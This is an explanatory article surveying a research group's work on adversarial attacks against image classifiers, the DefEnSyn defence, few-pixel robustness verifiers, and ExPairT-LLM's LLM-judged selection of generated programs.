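Before OPPSLA, Drachsler-Cohen had worked on program synthesis and on the analysis of neural networks, mostly in separate papers. The *Publications* list on her Technion site includes two papers from 2017, the year she obtained her doctorate there. *Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, written with Sharon Shoham and Eran Yahav, is about synthesis. *Learning Disjunctions of Predicates*, written with Nader Bshouty, Martin Vechev and Yahav, is about learning an unknown rule by asking queries.

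She then went to ETH Zurich, where she and her colleagues applied methods from program analysis and logic to neural networks. In a talk at the Technion, Drachsler-Cohen (2019) described AI2 (2018) as the first automated verifier able to certify large convolutional networks. AI2 uses abstract interpretation, which considers a whole set of inputs at once and computes a result that covers everything a program could do on them, though it may also include behaviors that can't occur. DL2 (2019) lets people train and query networks using logical statements. At the time, she aimed to develop verification and synthesis techniques for new kinds of software, including deep learning, blockchains and programmable computer networks.

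OPPSLA's closest forerunner is probably Mesery and Drachsler-Cohen's 2021 work on adversarial programs for multi-patch attacks, which change several small regions of a picture. The idea that these projects led to OPPSLA is an interpretation based on the order of the papers and the methods they share.

Drachsler-Cohen now describes her lab's focus as "bringing security guarantees to deep learning models". Her doctoral student Yuviler writes that he generates attacks with synthesis and formal methods to "deepen our understanding of network vulnerabilities" and help people detect and mitigate them. OPPSLA fits his description better than hers, because an attack can reveal a weakness but can't guarantee that there is none. The group's later work includes a defence and a series of verifiers.

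### Repairing a network with short programs

The defence is DefEnSyn, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen presented at the Static Analysis Symposium in 2025. It leaves the weights of a trained network alone and inserts a short program near the end. They split the network into an encoder E, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier C, which turns the features into class scores. In their experiments C is only the last layer, and it receives between 256 and 512 features. With a repair program P in between, the defended network computes

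N′(x) = C(P(E(x))).

The idea depends on two observations. An attack tends to change a few features a lot, and many features are strongly correlated with others. In one CIFAR-10 network, for example, an attack changed feature 4 much more than feature 8, and the two are strongly negatively correlated. Replacing feature 4 with feature 8 times a negative constant could therefore undo some of the damage, with little effect on ordinary pictures.

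The grammar for repair programs is small:

```
Program    ::= Assignment | Program ; Program
Assignment ::= v_i = Data | v_i = Op(Data, Data)
Op         ::= add | sub | mul | div | max | min
Data       ::= v_i | constant
```

Here v_i is the i-th feature. If an instruction divides by zero, the program skips it. DefEnSyn produced this program for a CIFAR-10 network:

```
v3   = v100 + 3.267
v136 = v2 / v51
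v121 = -3.761
```

It overwrites only three features. Readers can't interpret any part of it as a reason because nobody has said what feature 51 measures. OPPSLA's conditions are easier to interpret because they refer to pixels and scores.

The hard part is choosing which features to overwrite and which to read from. DefEnSyn learns this from short programs before moving to longer ones.

1. Attack the undefended network on 750 training images, and store the features of each original and each altered image.
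2. Sample a million programs with one instruction, at first choosing all features with equal probability. Score each program by the number of altered images it classifies correctly, plus λ times the number of originals it classifies correctly. (λ is normally 1.)
3. For each feature, average the scores of the programs that overwrite it, and separately those of the programs that read from it. Turn the two sets of averages into two probability distributions.
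4. Use these distributions to sample a million programs with two instructions, update the averages, and continue up to ten instructions. Stop early if the total score of the best 30 programs rises by less than 1%.
5. Return the 30 best programs that each overwrite a different set of features.

A full run tests ten million programs on 1,500 sets of stored features, which takes 15 billion evaluations. This is feasible because each evaluation runs only the program and the last layer. Synthesis for the ImageNet networks took 0.9 to 2.2 hours.

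Learning about features one at a time makes the search manageable, but it can miss two features that help only in combination. Each would have a poor average, because most programs that contain one don't contain the other. The method doesn't analyze dependencies between features, which Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen list as a limitation.

For each input, the defended network picks one of the 30 programs at random. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested this network on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. In the table, robust accuracy is the percentage of pictures the network still classifies correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is the percentage it classifies correctly without an attack. In these tests, L∞ attacks may change every colour value, each by at most 4/255.

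| Attack | Network | Robust accuracy, no defence | Robust accuracy, DefEnSyn | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L∞ | ConvNeXt | 7.69% | 77.38% | 0.20 points |
| Square, L∞ | DeiT | 4.99% | 76.44% | 0.44 points |
| Square, L2 | ResNet18 | 55.97% | 70.96% | 0.21 points |
| Square, L2 | ViT | 54.21% | 69.21% | 0.05 points |
| Pixle, L0 | ResNet18 | 10.71% | 40.75% | 1.06 points |
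| Sparse-RS, L0 | ResNet18 | 6.56% | 65.00% | 1.33 points |

The average gain against L0 attacks is 44 points, but it is 58 against Sparse-RS and 30 against Pixle. Pixle still fooled the defended network on about four in ten of the pictures the network would otherwise have classified correctly. The L0 tests used only ResNet18 and didn't include OPPSLA's own attack programs, so the two synthesizers haven't been tested against each other.

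### How much of the defence is randomness

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also varied the number of programs. With one program instead of 30, robust accuracy against the Square attack didn't rise. They expected this, because the attacker can query the defended network many times and adapt to a fixed program. The gains levelled off at about 20 programs.

Randomness probably works by making the attacker's comparisons unreliable. A score-based attack submits two pictures and keeps the one with the lower true-class score. If each query goes through a different program, the difference between the scores comes partly from the programs.

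An attacker who knew about this could submit each picture several times and average the scores. None of the reported tests did so. The attacks queried the defended network, so they could adapt to it in the ordinary way, but they ran with their default settings, and Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen describe no attack built to counter the random choice. Averaging 30 queries per picture would turn a 5,000-query attack into one of 150,000 queries. That is far too many for an attacker limited to a few thousand queries but manageable for one with plenty, so the high robust accuracies are decent evidence that the defense works against the first attacker and weak evidence that it works against the second.

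The programs contribute more than noise. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen inserted freshly generated random programs, clean accuracy fell from 71.88% to 27.09%, and robust accuracy reached only 26.21%. In the same test, synthesized programs gave 70.83% clean accuracy and 65.00% robust accuracy. A backdoor attack provides a cleaner comparison because the attacker doesn't adapt. In this attack, the network has learned to give a wrong answer whenever a small white square appears in the corner. A single program raised accuracy on pictures with the square from 15.89% to 43.06%, while a set of 30 raised it to only 34.18%.

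Their comparison with adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, needs the same caution. On ConvNeXt, adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 51.97%, took 49 hours and cut clean accuracy by more than 13 points. DefEnSyn did better on all three measures. But an attacker can average over DefEnSyn's random choice, and the adversarially trained network makes no such choice, so a stronger attack could narrow or reverse the gap in robust accuracy.

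### Why a failed attack is not a proof

DefEnSyn is an empirical defence, and Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen say it gives no guarantee. Running more attacks wouldn't give one either, since even CornerSearch doesn't test any of the colours between the eight corners.

A tiny invented network shows how those colours can matter. Let it look at one grey pixel with brightness v, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let its margin for the true class be

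m(v) = max(0, v − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − v) − 0.1.

The margin is 0.4 at black and at white, so the network is right there, but it is −0.1 at mid-grey, where the network is wrong. An attack that tried only the corners would fail here, although an adversarial example exists. The max(0, ·) units in ordinary networks make the margin a non-linear function of the colour, so its lowest value need not occur at a corner, as it would if the function were linear.

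Verifying a CIFAR-10 picture against one-pixel changes takes 1,024 separate proofs, one per location, each covering every colour at once. For each location, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is above zero, no colour at that location can change the answer.

The proof succeeds only if the bound is tight enough. For example, another invented margin, 0.6 − max(0, v − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − v), never falls below 0.1. A crude method bounds each max term by 0.5, which shows only that the margin is at least −0.4, too low to prove robustness. A better method bounds each term by a straight line, the first by 0.5v and the second by 0.5(1 − v). The two lines always add up to 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1, which proves robustness. In a large network, the errors in such bounds build up from layer to layer, so a verifier can fail to prove robustness even when no adversarial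 example exists.

### Proofs for a few pixels

The number of cases grows quickly as more pixels are allowed to change. The 784 pixels of an MNIST picture form about 16 billion sets of four and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Calzone, which Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published at OOPSLA in 2023, avoids checking each set separately by proving a stronger claim about larger blocks of pixels. If no change to a block of 30 pixels can fool the network, then no change to any four of them can either. Calzone therefore needs a covering design, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of four pixels lies inside at least one of them. For example, seven blocks of three pixels can cover all 21 pairs among seven pixels.

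When the verifier can't prove a block robust, Calzone covers that block with smaller ones and verifies those. If it reaches blocks of four pixels, it checks them with a slower, exact solver. Given enough time, it either proves robustness or finds an adversarial example.

Large blocks mean fewer proofs, but each is more likely to fail. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoVerD, which uses better coverings and predicts which will be fastest. To check one MNIST picture against changes in any four pixels, CoVerD compared a covering of 137,561 blocks, averaging 41 pixels, with one of 292,561 blocks, averaging 34. It selected the second because the verifier could prove about 94% of 34-pixel blocks but only 66% of 41-pixel ones. The analysis took 659,326 calls to the verifier and 23.5 minutes on eight graphics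 processors. On robust pictures, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. It also proved some pictures robust to changes in any six pixels.

The group's newest verifier uses a tighter bound. Verifiers normally bound a block of 30 pixels as if the attacker could change all 30, even when only four changes are allowed. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) showed how to count only the four pixels that could lower a linear bound the most. Adding this to CoVerD made it between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16. Shapira presented the three verifiers as a series in a 2025 thesis seminar, *Neural Network Robustness Verification of Few-Pixel Attacks*.

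In the newest paper, a small convolutional network classified 70 of the first 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Calzone verified that 61 of those 70 were robust to any one-pixel change, so no one-pixel attack, including OPPSLA's, could succeed on more than 9 of them, or about 13%. Without such an upper bound, a low success rate could mean either that the attack is poor or that most of the pictures have no one-pixel adversarial example. But the group tested these verifiers on fully connected and convolutional networks for small pictures, so their results don't provide a bound for the ImageNet networks that OPPSLA attacks.

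A different group, Deng, He and colleagues (2026), has since developed a faster verifier. *FocusBranch* lets some of the changed pixels lie outside the block. At five pixels, the verifier completed 87.2% of the test cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the improved CoVerD.

### Selecting programs written by language models

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also returned to choosing among programs in *ExPairT-LLM* (2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference. Given several solutions that a language model has written for one coding task, ExPairT-LLM tries to pick a correct one. OPPSLA can measure a candidate program by running it on training images, but ExPairT-LLM has no trusted answer to compare with, so it uses a language model as the judge.

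The judge answers two kinds of query. In a pairwise membership query, it compares two sets of outputs for the same inputs and picks the set that fits the task better. In a pairwise equivalence query, it decides whether two programs always agree and, if they don't, gives an input on which they differ.

Suppose the task is to return the length of a string, and one faulty candidate always returns 6. On the input "Banana", this candidate and the correct program both return 6, so ExPairT-LLM puts them in the same group. Candidates that return 5 or 4 form their own groups. The judge compares every pair of groups in a tournament, and the group that returned 6 wins. An equivalence query then produces the input "Apple", on which the two programs differ. ExPairT-LLM runs both to confirm this, splits the group, and asks the judge whether 5 or 6 is the better answer.

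If the judge never errs and at least one candidate is correct, this procedure always returns a correct program. The approach comes from exact learning, which studies how to identify an unknown rule by asking queries. It is therefore plausibly connected to Drachsler-Cohen's 2017 paper with Bshouty, though this is again an interpretation.

Real judges make mistakes, but the tournament can tolerate some of them because a correct group can lose a comparison and still have the most wins. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen calculate how often a correct group will win, assuming that the judge's errors are independent because the model has no memory between queries. That reason seems insufficient, since a model without memory can still misread the task the same way every time.

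The measured results don't depend on that assumption. With 25 candidates per task, ExPairT-LLM picked a correct program 13.0 percentage points more often, on average, than the best earlier method. On one benchmark, it needed about 26 queries per task. Removing the tournament lowered the success rate on that benchmark by 24.6 points, while removing the equivalence queries lowered it by 7.7. These success rates leave out tasks where every candidate was right or every candidate was wrong, so they measure how well the method picks among candidates, not how often a language model solves a coding task. The method has to compare outputs, so it excludes programs that only update stored data and programs that may give different answers on the same input.
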